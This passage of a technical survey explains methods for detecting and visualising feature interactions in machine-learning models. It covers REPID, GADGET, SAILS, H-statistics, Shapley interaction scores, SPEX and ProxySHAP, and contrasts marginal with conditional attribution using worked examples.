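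In *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) criticise VINE because the analyst must choose the number of clusters and the rules can overlap. In their simulation, two clusters divided the curves sensibly. When they asked for five clusters, VINE merged them into three, two of which still mixed curves of different shapes.

REPID finds the groups and the rules together, using a decision tree. It first centres each ICE curve on its own mean and measures how far the curves in a group are from their average:

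spread = Σₖ Σᵢ (centred curve of case i at vₖ − average centred curve at vₖ)²

The algorithm tries every split on every other feature, keeps the one that leaves the smallest total spread in the two resulting groups, and repeats the search within each group. In the example, the centred curves are x₁ and −x₁. Splitting on x₂ reduces the spread to zero.

Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on a random forest trained on simulated data in which the slope of x₂ was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃. The first split used x₃ and removed 83.5% of the spread. The next two used x₁ and brought the total to 97.5%. In a model trained on real data about the Titanic's passengers, splits on sex, class, fare and port of embarkation removed only 64% of the spread in the effect of age on survival, so the regional curves still hide considerable differences. Decision trees are also known to be unstable,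 although the rankings of the interacting features were stable when Herbinger and colleagues repeated their simulations.

REPID produces separate regions for every feature the analyst plots, so ten features could mean ten different ways of dividing the same cases. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) generalises the method to GADGET, which looks for one set of regions that reduces the spread for several features at once. The analyst chooses which features to draw and which may define the regions. In a test close to the running example, the slope of x₁ was 3 when x₃ was positive and −3 otherwise. GADGET split a neural network's cases at x₃ = −0.003 and removed 99% of the spread across all three features.

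GADGET also works with ALE and Shapley values. With Shapley values, the regional slopes in that test were half as steep as with PD, because a Shapley value gives each feature half of a two-way interaction. Recalculating the Shapley values inside each region restores the full slope but takes more computation.

More splits bring the regional curves closer to the individual ones, but leave more regions to read. To avoid splitting on chance differences, the GADGET paper adds a test called PINT. It repeatedly shuffles the target and retrains the model, and records how much spread appears when there is nothing to learn. Only features with clearly more spread than this go into the search for regions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a similar measure of spread to find regions where an additive model is adequate.

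### Interactions that vary continuously

A few regions work well when the other feature acts as a switch, and less well when the effect changes gradually. In the running example, with x₂ on the horizontal axis, the slope for each case equals its value of x₁, which can be anything between −1 and 1. The best single split is at x₁ = 0, and it produces two curves with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5. Cases with slopes of 0.05 and 0.95 then share one curve. Cases with slopes of 0.01 and −0.01 behave almost identically but appear on curves that slope in opposite directions.

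The split removes 75% of the spread. In general, G equal regions remove a share of 1 − 1/G², so four regions remove 94% and ten remove 99%. A reader who sees only the two curves could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model treats the cases as two distinct types.

*SAILS* gives a more realistic example, an invented model of electricity use. REPID correctly separates weekdays from weekends, but when the hour of day also interacts smoothly with temperature, the regional curves no longer represent the individual curves.

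### SAILS

SAILS (2026) draws the form of an interaction without dividing the cases into regions. The analyst picks one feature, say x₁, and the method searches for other features that change its slope. As in ALE, it divides the range of x₁ into intervals and computes each case's slope from the model's outputs at the edges of the interval containing that case. x₁ is almost constant within a narrow interval, so slopes there can differ between cases only because x₁ interacts with other features. For x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the slope is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂, and the variation within an interval comes almost entirely from 0.5x₂.

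In each interval, SAILS then fits a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the slopes from the other features:

slope ≈ constant + s₂(x₂) + s₃(x₃) + …

Each s is a smooth curve. If s₂ is flat in every interval, x₂ does not change the slope of x₁. To detect interactions, the method tests whether each curve differs from zero, combines the results across intervals, corrects for the number of features tested, and flags a feature when the final value is below 0.05. The paper describes this value as a heuristic because the slopes come straight from the model and lack the random errors that the test assumes. The method also relies on an unproved conjecture that the curves approximate the slopes of the functional ANOVA interactions.

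SAILS next compares each feature's curves across the intervals to decide how to draw the interaction:

| Form | Example | Curves across intervals | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in x₁ | x₁x₂ or x₁·exp(x₃) | The same | One curve, showing how the other feature changes the slope of x₁ |
| Product-separable | x₁²x₄ | The same shape in different sizes | One curve, showing relative size |
| Neither | sin(πx₁x₆) | Different shapes | One curve per interval |

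The method checks for a linear form by fitting a single curve to the results from all intervals. It checks for a product-separable form the same way, after dividing each curve by its value at a fixed reference point to remove differences in size. A form qualifies if the single curve explains at least 90% of the variation. For the running example, the surrogate curve is s₂(x₂) = x₂ in every interval, so the drawing needs only two points, +1 and −1.

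The drawing for product-separable forms is easy to misread. The simulations used −0.8 as the reference point, so x₁²x₄ is drawn as the line −1.25x₄. The line slopes downwards although the factor x₄ slopes upwards, and it doesn't show that x₁ is squared. The general drawing, with one curve per interval, avoids both problems and works for any pair of features. SAILS produces it by adding up the surrogate curves from left to right and removing main effects, much as in second-order ALE.

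The simulations used nine features between −1 and 1, three of which (x₇, x₈ and x₉) had no effect. The basic formula contained main effects and five interactions with x₁: x₁x₂, x₁·exp(x₃), x₁²x₄, x₁²·log(|x₅| + 1) and sin(πx₁x₆). For each of four settings, the researchers drew 1,000 cases 30 times and used 19 intervals. They applied SAILS to the formula itself instead of a trained model, so they knew the right answers.

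| Setting | Detection | Sorting | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Independent features | Correct, with very few false alarms | Correct for all forms | Close to the true shapes, except at the kink in the x₅ term |
| II. Correlations of about 0.3, 0.55 and 0.85 between x₁ and x₂, x₃ and x₄ | Still reliable | Correct for linear forms, unreliable for product-separable ones | Less accurate, with curves for x₄ covering only part of its range |
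| III. Independent features, plus x₁x₂x₃ | Low error rates | Correct for linear forms, no product-separable forms found | Linear curves close to the truth but rougher |
| IV. As III, plus cos(πx₁x₂x₄) and x₁²x₅x₆² | Weaker for x₅, with slightly more false alarms | No linear or product-separable forms found | A mixture of pairwise and larger interactions |

In setting II, x₇ also had a correlation of about 0.85 with x₁, and SAILS correctly found no interaction. This is good evidence that the detection step does not flag correlation as interaction.

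Sorting fails when features are correlated because each surrogate curve must average zero over the cases in its own interval. In the x₁x₂ example, now with continuous features, if x₂ averages 0 in one interval and 0.5 in another, the surrogate curves are x₂ and x₂ − 0.5. Dividing each curve by its value at x₂ = −0.8 should make them match, but at x₂ = 0.8 the results are −1 and −0.23. For x₄, the correlation was so high that no reference point fell within the data in every interval, so the researchers could not compute the measure.

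Interactions among three or more features are a problem because the surrogate is a sum of one-feature curves and cannot represent a product such as x₂x₃. The product-separability measure deteriorated even for features outside the larger interaction. The paper suggests checking how well the surrogates fit the slopes, since a poor fit could indicate a larger interaction. This check would have missed the problem in the simulations, where the average fit was perfect to three decimal places in all four settings. Each surrogate had only about 53 cases and nearly as many adjustable coefficients, so it could fit almost anything. The paper acknowledges that the fit score cannot detect overfitting. Testing the surrogates on held-out cases would be more informative.

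The researchers also applied SAILS to trained models, where the correct plot is unknown. In setting I, a support vector machine and boosted trees predicted new cases about equally well, but the support vector machine's plots were mostly linear, while the trees' plots were jagged and often bunched together. Some of the jaggedness is genuine, because tree models change in steps, but some may come from smooth surrogates fitting those steps badly.

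Finally, they trained boosted trees to predict hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, and examined the effect of solar radiation. The model explained 92% of the variation in new data. SAILS detected interactions between radiation and all six other features, but none of these interactions met the threshold for a simpler drawing. In the general drawings, low radiation went with higher predicted use during the day, when overcast skies make lighting necessary. Predicted use was also higher when radiation and temperature were both low or both high, which the paper attributes to heating and cooling. These explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't independently check that the drawings match what the trees learned.

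### Choosing among the displays

| Display | Features in one picture | What it averages away | Must the analyst know the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD curve | One | All differences between cases | No, but it shows no interactions |
| ICE curves | One, or two with colour | Nothing, though curves may cover each other | Only to choose the colour |
| PD heatmap | Two | Effects of all other features | Yes |
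| First-order ALE | One | Differences between cases in the same interval | No, but it shows no interactions |
| Second-order ALE | Two | Differences between cases in the same cell, after removing main effects | Yes |
| VINE and REPID | One, plus those in the rules | Differences within a group | No |
| GADGET | Several, in separate panels, plus those in the rules | Differences within a region | No |
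| SAILS | Two | Interactions among three or more features | No, only one of the two |

FINCH, the tool by Kleinau and colleagues from the first worked example, explains a single case by adding one feature at a time. A grey curve shows the average over all cases, a purple one the average for the current subset, and a paler one the previous step. The tool hides older curves to keep the plot readable. For bicycle rentals, an analyst can start with the hour, then add weekends and then winter, which makes a three-feature interaction visible without a three-dimensional plot.

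Most of these displays can miss a three-feature interaction. Suppose the model is x₁x₂x₃, where x₃ is a second switch like x₂ and independent of it. The heatmap for x₁ and x₂ is blank because x₃ averages zero, as with xyz earlier. The SAILS surrogate curves are flat for the same reason. No single split reduces the spread in REPID, so it makes no splits if it requires each one to help. VINE can separate the rising curves from the falling ones, but no rule based on one feature describes either group. FINCH shows a flat curve for x₁ that stays flat when the analyst adds x₂ and slopes only after they add x₃. The ICE plot still shows a clear X, but it doesn't show which features cause it.

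## Scores and network plots that show which inputs interact

Twenty features form 190 pairs, too many to inspect one heatmap at a time. Analysts therefore often start by computing a score for each pair, which measures how strongly the two features interact but not what form the interaction takes. They can show all the scores in one plot and then make detailed plots of only the strongest pairs.

### The H-statistic

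The best-known global score is the H-statistic, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It compares the PD heatmap of two features with the sum of their two PD curves. If the features don't interact, the heatmap equals the sum. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, give the formula as

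H² = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ²

The sums run over the cases in the data, with each PD function evaluated at that case's values and shifted to average zero. H² is roughly the share of the variation in the heatmap that the two curves cannot reproduce. Three variations on the earlier example, with x₁ uniform between −1 and 1 and x₂ equal to +1 or −1, show how the denominator affects the score:

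| Model | H | H without the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 0.58 |
| 5x₁ + x₁x₂ | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 0.01x₁x₂ | 1 | 0.0058 |

The first two models contain the same interaction, but the large main effect in the second lowers its score. The third model hardly responds to either feature and still has the highest score. Inglis and colleagues warn that when the heatmap is nearly flat, small fluctuations can produce a high but meaningless H. They therefore drop the denominator and take the square root of the average squared difference, which is in the same units as the model's output (log-odds for a classifier).

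The product x₁x₂x₃, which most of the earlier displays missed, is an extreme case. If x₃ averages zero, H for the pair x₁ and x₂ is zero divided by zero. In a real sample it is one sampling error divided by another, so it could be high or low. The version without the denominator stays close to zero, so it doesn't falsely indicate a pairwise interaction, but it also misses the three-feature one.

H is also slow to compute. With 1,000 cases, each of the 1,000 points on the heatmap is an average of 1,000 predictions, so one pair of inputs needs a million predictions. Analysts usually work with a sample of the cases, which makes the scores noisier.

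### Drawing the scores of a whole model

Inglis and colleagues wrote vivid, an R package that draws these scores in two ways. The first is a square heatmap with one row and one column per feature. It shows one cell per pair, unlike a PD heatmap. Darker purple means a stronger interaction, and green cells on the diagonal show how important each feature is by itself. The package groups features that interact strongly with each other and moves the most important ones to the top left.

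The second is a network plot. Each feature is a dot whose size and colour represent its importance. Each line between two dots represents an interaction, and thicker, darker lines represent higher scores. The analyst can hide the weak lines and can also colour clusters of interacting features.

For a random forest trained to predict how many new students enrol at US colleges, the same three features stood out in both pictures: the number of applications, the number of applicants accepted and the number of full-time undergraduates. All three pairs had high interaction scores. But the features are strongly correlated, and their PD heatmaps look like simple sums of two rising curves. Inglis and colleagues conclude that these interactions, which have the most prominent lines in the network, are probably spurious.

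A similar problem arose in a model of cervical cancer risk. The number of sexual partners and the number of past sexually transmitted infections each had low importance but a strong interaction score. Inglis and colleagues note that an analyst who looked only at importance might wrongly discard them. Yet the PD heatmap for this pair looked flat, possibly because all the heatmaps shared a colour scale, which can hide weak interactions. The network plot showed every pair that scored above 0.08 on the log-odds scale, a typical deviation of only about 8% in the odds. The researchers chose this cut-off after looking at the distribution of scores, and a different cut-off would have produced a different network.

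### Scores for one prediction

Scores for a single prediction start from a function ν(S), the model's output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the rest take baseline values. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_T [t!(n − t − 1)! / n!] · [ν(T ∪ {i}) − ν(T)]

T runs over every subset of the other features, and t is the number of features in T. The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

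For a pair, the change from adding one feature becomes the leftover from four queries:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = ν(T ∪ {i, j}) − ν(T ∪ {i}) − ν(T ∪ {j}) + ν(T)

The Shapley interaction index averages this leftover over all subsets of the remaining features:

φᵢⱼ = Σ_T [t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

Three hypothetical lenders that penalise short credit histories and large debts illustrate what the pair score adds. The first applies a penalty only when an applicant has both problems (AND), the second when an applicant has at least one (OR), and the third charges half a unit for each problem. The next table explains the penalty for an applicant with both problems, input (1, 1), measured from the baseline (0, 0).

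| Rule | Neither | One alone | Both | Shapley value of each feature | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Half a unit each | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under AND, the feature added first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, and under OR the reverse is true. Each feature averages 0.5 over the two orders under either rule, so a chart with one bar per feature looks the same for all three lenders. But paying off the debts removes the whole penalty under AND, half of it under the third rule and none of it under OR. The applicant can tell which rule applies only from the pair score, just as the centred tables of AND and OR differed only in the sign of the interaction.

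*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) describes a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. Which label applies depends on the output the analyst chose to explain. If the lender explains the credit score instead of the penalty, every sign flips, so AND gets −1.

### Three ways to complete the scores

The Shapley values and pair scores do not add up to the prediction. For AND, they sum to 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, although the penalty is 1. When only single features and pairs are scored, k-SII corrects this by subtracting half of each pair's score from the score of each feature in the pair, leaving the pair scores unchanged. The feature scores are then 0 and 0 for AND, with a pair score of +1, and 1 and 1 for OR, with a pair score of −1. Both sets sum to 1.

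Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, two other extensions of the Shapley value, also add up correctly. With two features they agree with k-SII. With more features, if an analyst asks only for scores for single features and pairs, the three methods distribute the larger interactions among those scores differently. Shapley-Taylor scores each feature by its effect when added alone to the baseline, and assigns everything else to the pairs. Faith-Shap uses a weighted least-squares fit to choose the scores whose sums best reproduce ν over all subsets. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) trace the differences to the choice of axioms and consider it an open question whether there is a single right definition.

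The differences can be large. Suppose the model outputs 1 only when all four of its features are present:

| Method | Score of each feature | Score of each of the six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| k-SII | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.17 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.20 | 0.30 |

The scores in each row sum to the full output of 1, but the pair scores differ by a factor of two. The negative scores in the first and last rows are easy to misread, because no feature ever lowers this model's output. They offset pair scores that sum to more than 1. A plot of these scores is therefore hard to interpret unless its caption names the method.

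### Reading a network plot

The Python package shapiq draws the scores for one prediction as a network. Each dot represents a feature's own score, and each line a pair's score. Dot size and line thickness show the magnitude, red means positive and blue means negative. With k-SII scores, the AND lender's plot has no visible dots, only a thick red line between the two features' positions. The OR lender's plot has two large red dots joined by an equally thick blue line.

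To estimate the prediction after one feature returns to its baseline value, a reader can subtract the values of its dot and every line attached to it from the current prediction. This gives the correct result for both AND, 1 − (0 + 1) = 0, and OR, 1 − (1 − 1) = 1. The same calculation would be meaningless in vivid, because its lines have no sign and summarise the whole dataset.

The subtraction is exact only if no interaction involves more than two features. For example, Shapley-Taylor gives the same scores to the four-feature AND and to a model that averages the six possible two-feature ANDs: 0 for each feature and one sixth for each pair. Their network plots are therefore identical. But when one feature returns to its baseline, the first model's output drops from 1 to 0, while the second's drops to 0.5. The pair scores don't show this difference, just as the bars didn't show the difference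 between AND and OR.

An interaction among three or more features can also remove the line between two of them. In the model x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃, evaluated at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ beyond their separate effects is 1 without x₃ and −1 with it. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero, so the plot shows no line between x₁ and x₂, even though they interact strongly in both cases.

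How much this matters depends on the model. In benchmarks by Muschalik and colleagues, Shapley values combined with pairwise interactions reproduced the models' outputs much better than Shapley values alone, although accuracy fell when larger interactions dominated. Faith-Shap improved every time they allowed larger groups, but k-SII and Shapley-Taylor did not always improve. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applied these scores to the settings that control how a model learns. Some larger interactions appeared, but single settings and small groups explained most of the improvement from tuning.

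### UpSet plots

An UpSet plot can show scores for feature groups of any size, with one column per group. Filled dots joined by a vertical line mark the group's members, and a bar above them shows the group's score. Columns usually run from the largest absolute score to the smallest.

If the analyst computes scores for groups of up to four features, a reader can immediately tell the two models apart. The four-feature AND appears as one column with four dots and a bar of height 1. The average of the two-feature ANDs appears as six columns, each with two dots and a bar of height one sixth.

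An UpSet plot can get long, because even ten features have 175 possible groups of one, two or three. It therefore normally shows only the largest scores, and the hidden ones may add up to a substantial amount. A feature that takes part in many interactions is also harder to spot in an UpSet plot than in a network plot. Muschalik and colleagues warn that pictures of larger interactions can overload readers and lead them to misinterpret the model.

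### Directed interaction graphs

A pair score is symmetric, so it cannot show that one feature makes another irrelevant while remaining important itself. In *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions*, Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023) draw arrows between features instead. An arrow from i to j means that j still influences the output when i is present. They calculate its strength with the Shapley formula for j, but include only subsets that contain i.

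Masoomi and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that classified the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. In the ordinary Shapley values, "surprisingly" appeared to push strongly towards a positive label. The graph had an arrow from "surprisingly" to "worst" but none from "worst" to "surprisingly", so "surprisingly" had no influence once "worst" was present. No arrow joined "worst" and "awful" in either direction, which they interpret as a sign that the words are interchangeable.

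Readers who are used to other network plots can easily misread these graphs, because a missing arrow means redundancy instead of independence. The OR lender's graph has no arrows. The AND lender's graph has arrows in both directions, but so does the graph for the third lender, whose features do not interact.

### The cost of asking about every subset

An exact calculation queries the model on all 2ⁿ subsets of n features. Sixteen features need 65,536 queries, 20 need about a million and 30 need about a billion. Software such as shapiq therefore estimates the scores from a sample of subsets. The SHAP-IQ method of Fumagalli and colleagues uses each query to update every score, and its estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows. In the shapiq benchmarks, however, no sampling method was best for every kind of task.

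Sampling reduces the number of queries but not the number of scores. A 1,000-word text has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods that list every possible interaction only work for about 20 inputs.

### SPEX

SPEX avoids the list by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It masks words in the text, records the language model's output, and represents the result as a sum with one term for every group of words G:

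output = Σ_G F(G) · (−1)^(number of words in G that remain visible)

Each term changes sign whenever one of its words appears or disappears. For an AND of two words, this sum is the centred version of AND from earlier, with four terms of size 0.25. Mathematicians call the numbers F(G) Fourier coefficients, and analysts can convert them into Shapley, Banzhaf or other interaction scores. (Banzhaf scores resemble Shapley scores but weight all subsets equally.)

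The search has three steps:

1. SPEX chooses the masks so that the terms fall into 256 bins, and the outputs reveal the total in each bin. If few terms are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats the queries with certain words switched between masked and visible. The sign of a large term changes according to which of its words SPEX switched, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. SPEX chooses the switches with an error-correcting code, like those that protect digital messages from noise, so that small terms in the same bin rarely spoil the identification.
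3. It subtracts the terms it has identified, which may leave other large terms alone in their bins, and searches again.

SPEX does this with three different sets of bins. The number of queries grows slowly with text length, from about 16,000 for ten words to about 43,000 for 1,000 words. A 1,000-word text has more than ten times that many pairs of words.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews using DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. They also tested it on DROP and HotpotQA, two sets of questions about written passages, using the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The inputs were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were sentences. Held-out fit, or R², is the share of variation in the model's output that the identified terms predict on 10,000 random masks.

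| Task | Inputs per text | Queries per text | R² of SPEX | R² of the best method without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 35,328–39,168 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 39,168–43,008 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

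Including interactions improved the fit in every row, which is good evidence that single-word scores leave out part of the model's behavior. But SPEX's remaining error is large, with 29% of the variation unexplained for the longest reviews and nearly half for DROP. Its R² of 1.00 for reviews of 8 to 15 words is not very informative, because SPEX makes more queries than there are possible masks for a text of up to 14 words. Random masks also remove about half of the words, so the fit describes the model's response to badly damaged text.

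On some shorter HotpotQA examples, methods that list every interaction fitted slightly better than SPEX. On examples with 16 to 31 sentences, a method that included all triples scored 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. SPEX's advantage is that it still works when there are too many interactions to list.

On HotpotQA, the groups SPEX identified also overlapped more than those of competing methods with the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat set of sentences, while the explanation consists of interactions. The overlap shows that SPEX selected relevant sentences, but not that the model combined them as the scores suggest.

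Kang and colleagues also examined why OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini failed an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. The strongest harmful interaction joined both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, which is plausible, but the interaction alone does not prove it.

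For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, many words in the puzzle's last sentence had harmful scores, and deleting that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This is a useful check because it tests a prediction from the explanation, though that prediction is mainly about single words.

### ProxySPEX

Running tens of thousands of queries per text is impractical for many large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number about tenfold by using a second regularity, which is that when a large group has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually do too. In sentiment classification and image captioning, removing one member from a top-ranked group produced another top-ranked group more than 80% of the time.

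ProxySPEX masks random words, runs the language model on the masked text and trains boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks. It then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fit of the full set. Trees suit this task because they add one feature at a time, so they can easily find a large interaction whose smaller parts already improve the prediction.

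This regularity may partly come from the Fourier transform itself. A pure AND of three words has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the words, including the empty one. It would look perfectly hierarchical even though the words have no effect unless all three are present. The pattern helps the search, but it does not show that the language model builds large interactions from smaller ones.

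The tests covered film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. They used DistilBERT for the reviews, CLIP for the images and versions of Llama for DROP and HotpotQA. The Llama models have 8 billion parameters according to the main text, but 3 billion according to the appendix. For n inputs, Butler and colleagues set the number of queries at 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n·log₂(n), which is 4,096 to 16,384 for 256 words.

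ProxySPEX fit 1,000 held-out test masks per example roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one weight per input. SPEX was competitive with the linear model only at the larger query budgets. ProxySPEX reduced running time about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, less than it reduced the number of queries, because training the trees also takes time.

ProxySPEX does worse when large interactions appear without their smaller parts. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with artificial functions made of ten five-feature terms. REPID failed on x₁x₂x₃ for the same reason. No single split helps, so a tree-building algorithm has no basis for choosing its first split.

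### Successors in 2026

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in language models and found that a small fraction were large and most were close to zero, which supports the assumption behind both methods.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) points out a different weakness. ProxySPEX calculates the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model the trees imitate. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, also trains trees but calculates Shapley and Banzhaf interactions directly from them, without Fourier coefficients. This is much faster for deep trees. ProxySHAP can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them as a correction.

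Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated the scores more accurately than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by a wide margin. ProxySPEX had previously been the best method with few queries, and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, had been the best with many. ProxySHAP also handled more than 1,000 features. However, the correction becomes noisy as the number of features and the size of the groups increase, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. On captioned images with 60 to 72 inputs, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

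Thies and colleagues could check the scores against exact values by brute force only for up to 25 features. For larger tables they used tree-based models, whose exact scores are easy to calculate but which may be unusually easy for a tree-based method to imitate. They acknowledge this possible advantage, and ProxySHAP also did better on other kinds of models. For a language model processing a long text, there are no exact scores to compare with. Without the correction, an analyst has to rely on held-out fit to judge whether a line in the network plot represents an interaction in the language model or only in the trees.

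## Faithful to the model or faithful to the data

Shapley values and interaction scores depend on which values replace a feature treated as absent. The simplest choice is a single baseline value, but much software averages the model's output over many replacement values from the data. The analyst then has to decide whether the replacements must be plausible given the record's other values. For example, if the calculation removes the age of a retired woman of 70, it could replace it with any age in the data, including 6, or only with ages at which people are retired. Curves and heatmaps require the same decision, because the analyst can query the model on artificial combinations of values or only on combinations that occur.

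### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

With S again the features that keep their values from the case x, and R the rest, the two treatments are

marginal: ν(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: ν(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

where E is an average over the data. The marginal version copies the R features from randomly chosen cases. The conditional version copies them only from cases that match x on the S features. If the features are independent, the two agree. Researchers also call the marginal version interventional or off-manifold, and the conditional version observational or on-manifold. The manifold is the region of possible inputs where real cases lie.

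A PD curve is the marginal formula with one feature in S, so it uses artificial combinations of feature values. The H-statistic does too, because it compares PD functions. The conditional counterpart of a PD curve, which Apley calls an M plot, averages only over cases whose actual value for the feature is close to the plotted value.

According to Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, the paper that introduced SHAP defined absent features conditionally but computed them marginally, as an approximation. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that most of the commonly used software uses the marginal version. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a more extreme variant that draws each absent feature separately, so the replacement values may not be consistent with each other. Analysts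 in that study rated this variant the clearest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that any paper reporting Shapley values state which version it computes. This is sensible because the bars don't show which one was used.

### Two models that agree on every real case

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are both 0 in half of the cases and both 2 in the rest. One model is f = x₁·x₂ and the other is g = x₁². Both models output 0 when the features are 0 and 4 when they are 2, so no test on real data can distinguish them. But f multiplies the two features, while g ignores x₂. The table shows explanations of the output of 4 at (2, 2).

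| Model and treatment | Neither kept | Only x₁ kept | Only x₂ kept | Both kept | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, marginal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| g, marginal | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| f, conditional | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| g, conditional | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |

When only x₁ keeps its value of 2, the marginal treatment sets x₂ to 0 half of the time. The query (2, 0) never occurs in the data, and f outputs 0 there while g outputs 4. The models' marginal scores differ only because of such queries. Under the conditional treatment, x₁ = 2 implies x₂ = 2, so this query is never made and the models get identical scores.

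The conditional pair score is −2 because the features are redundant in the data, so once either is known, the other adds nothing. A network plot of g would therefore show a blue line between x₁ and x₂ even though g has no interaction. For f, the line would be red under one treatment and blue under the other, while both Shapley values would be 1 under either treatment.

Other calculations restricted to real cases can't distinguish the models either. König and colleagues define a pure interaction as what remains of a model after subtracting the additive function that fits it best on the data. Here x₁² is additive and fits f perfectly, so the pure interaction is zero for both models.

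Correlated features can cause this problem even if they aren't identical. Fumagalli and colleagues derive a nonzero conditional interaction for a linear model with correlated features. For example, suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, and both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1, and a correlation of 0.5. At (1, 1), keeping x₁ raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.5, so the expected output is 1.5 with either feature alone and 2 with both. The conditional score for the pair is therefore 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1, although the model only adds the features and the marginal score is 0.

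ALE is a compromise because it queries the model only a short distance from the data. If the shared value could be any number between 0 and 2, the leftover across a small square with sides h, starting from a real case, would be h² for f and 0 for g, so ALE would separate the two models.

### The causal argument for marginal queries

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right in principle, so nobody should try to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately. In their view, the explanation is about the program that turns inputs into an output. A patient's age and blood pressure may have common causes, but the values entered into the program are separate inputs, and each is a cause of the output.

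The effect of a cause is what happens when someone changes it and leaves the other causes alone. Setting the age input by hand doesn't affect the blood pressure input, so blood pressure should keep its usual distribution, which gives the marginal formula. Averaging the output over records observed to have a high age mixes the effects of age and blood pressure, because those records also tend to have high blood pressure.

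An input that the program ignores then gets no credit. The conditional version breaks this rule. For g at (2, 2), it gives x₁ and x₂ a Shapley value of 1 each, although g ignores x₂.

If the question is what the function computes, these premises are hard to dispute. The experiments add less support. Janzing and colleagues compared both kinds of Shapley value with the known contributions of features in linear models, on simulated data and on recordings from smartphone sensors, and concluded that marginal values were the better choice. But they defined a known contribution as the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so conditional values could not have done better.

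### What models do where there are no data

The argument for marginal queries depends on treating the model's output at (2, 0) as meaningful, but training gave the model no information about that point. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat an example in which shuffling a dataset can produce retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A model returns a prediction for such inputs, but it has to extrapolate.

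Apley shows how this can badly distort a PD curve. He generated 200 cases close to the line x₂ = x₁, with a target of x₁ + x₂², and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. At low values of x₁, the PD curve was far too high because the average included inputs with a low x₁ and a high x₂. The data contained no such cases, and the tree happened to predict high values for them. Apley then fitted neural networks to 50 new samples with noise in the target. Many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful, while the ALE curves were close to the true effects every time.

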